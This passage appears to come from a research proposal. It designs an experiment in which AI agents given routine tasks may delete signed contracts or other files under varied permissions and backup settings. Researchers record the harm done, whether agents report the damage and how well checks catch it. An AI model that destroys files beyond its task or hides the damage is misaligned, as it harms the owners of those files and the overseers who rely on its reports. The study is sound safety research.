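Every agent would get the same innocent request, to free disk space or prepare the March report. The researchers would then vary three things separately:

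- permissions, by giving the account access to delete files in the target folder or withholding it
- targets, by filling the folder with disposable exports or with signed contracts
- stakes, by keeping backups or switching them off

Including every combination gives eight contexts, or 32 cells across the four groups. Each cell needs many runs because harm may be rare. By the usual formula, an experiment needs roughly 430 runs per carrier for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% harm rate from a 5% one.

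The researchers should record whether each run caused harm, how much it destroyed, and whether the agent reported the damage. They could estimate n from runs in changed contexts and m from runs in the original context. Repeating the runs with different checks would give g_c and g_n for each check. The researchers would have to get q from the logs of agents in ordinary use, because in the experiment they choose how often the context changes.
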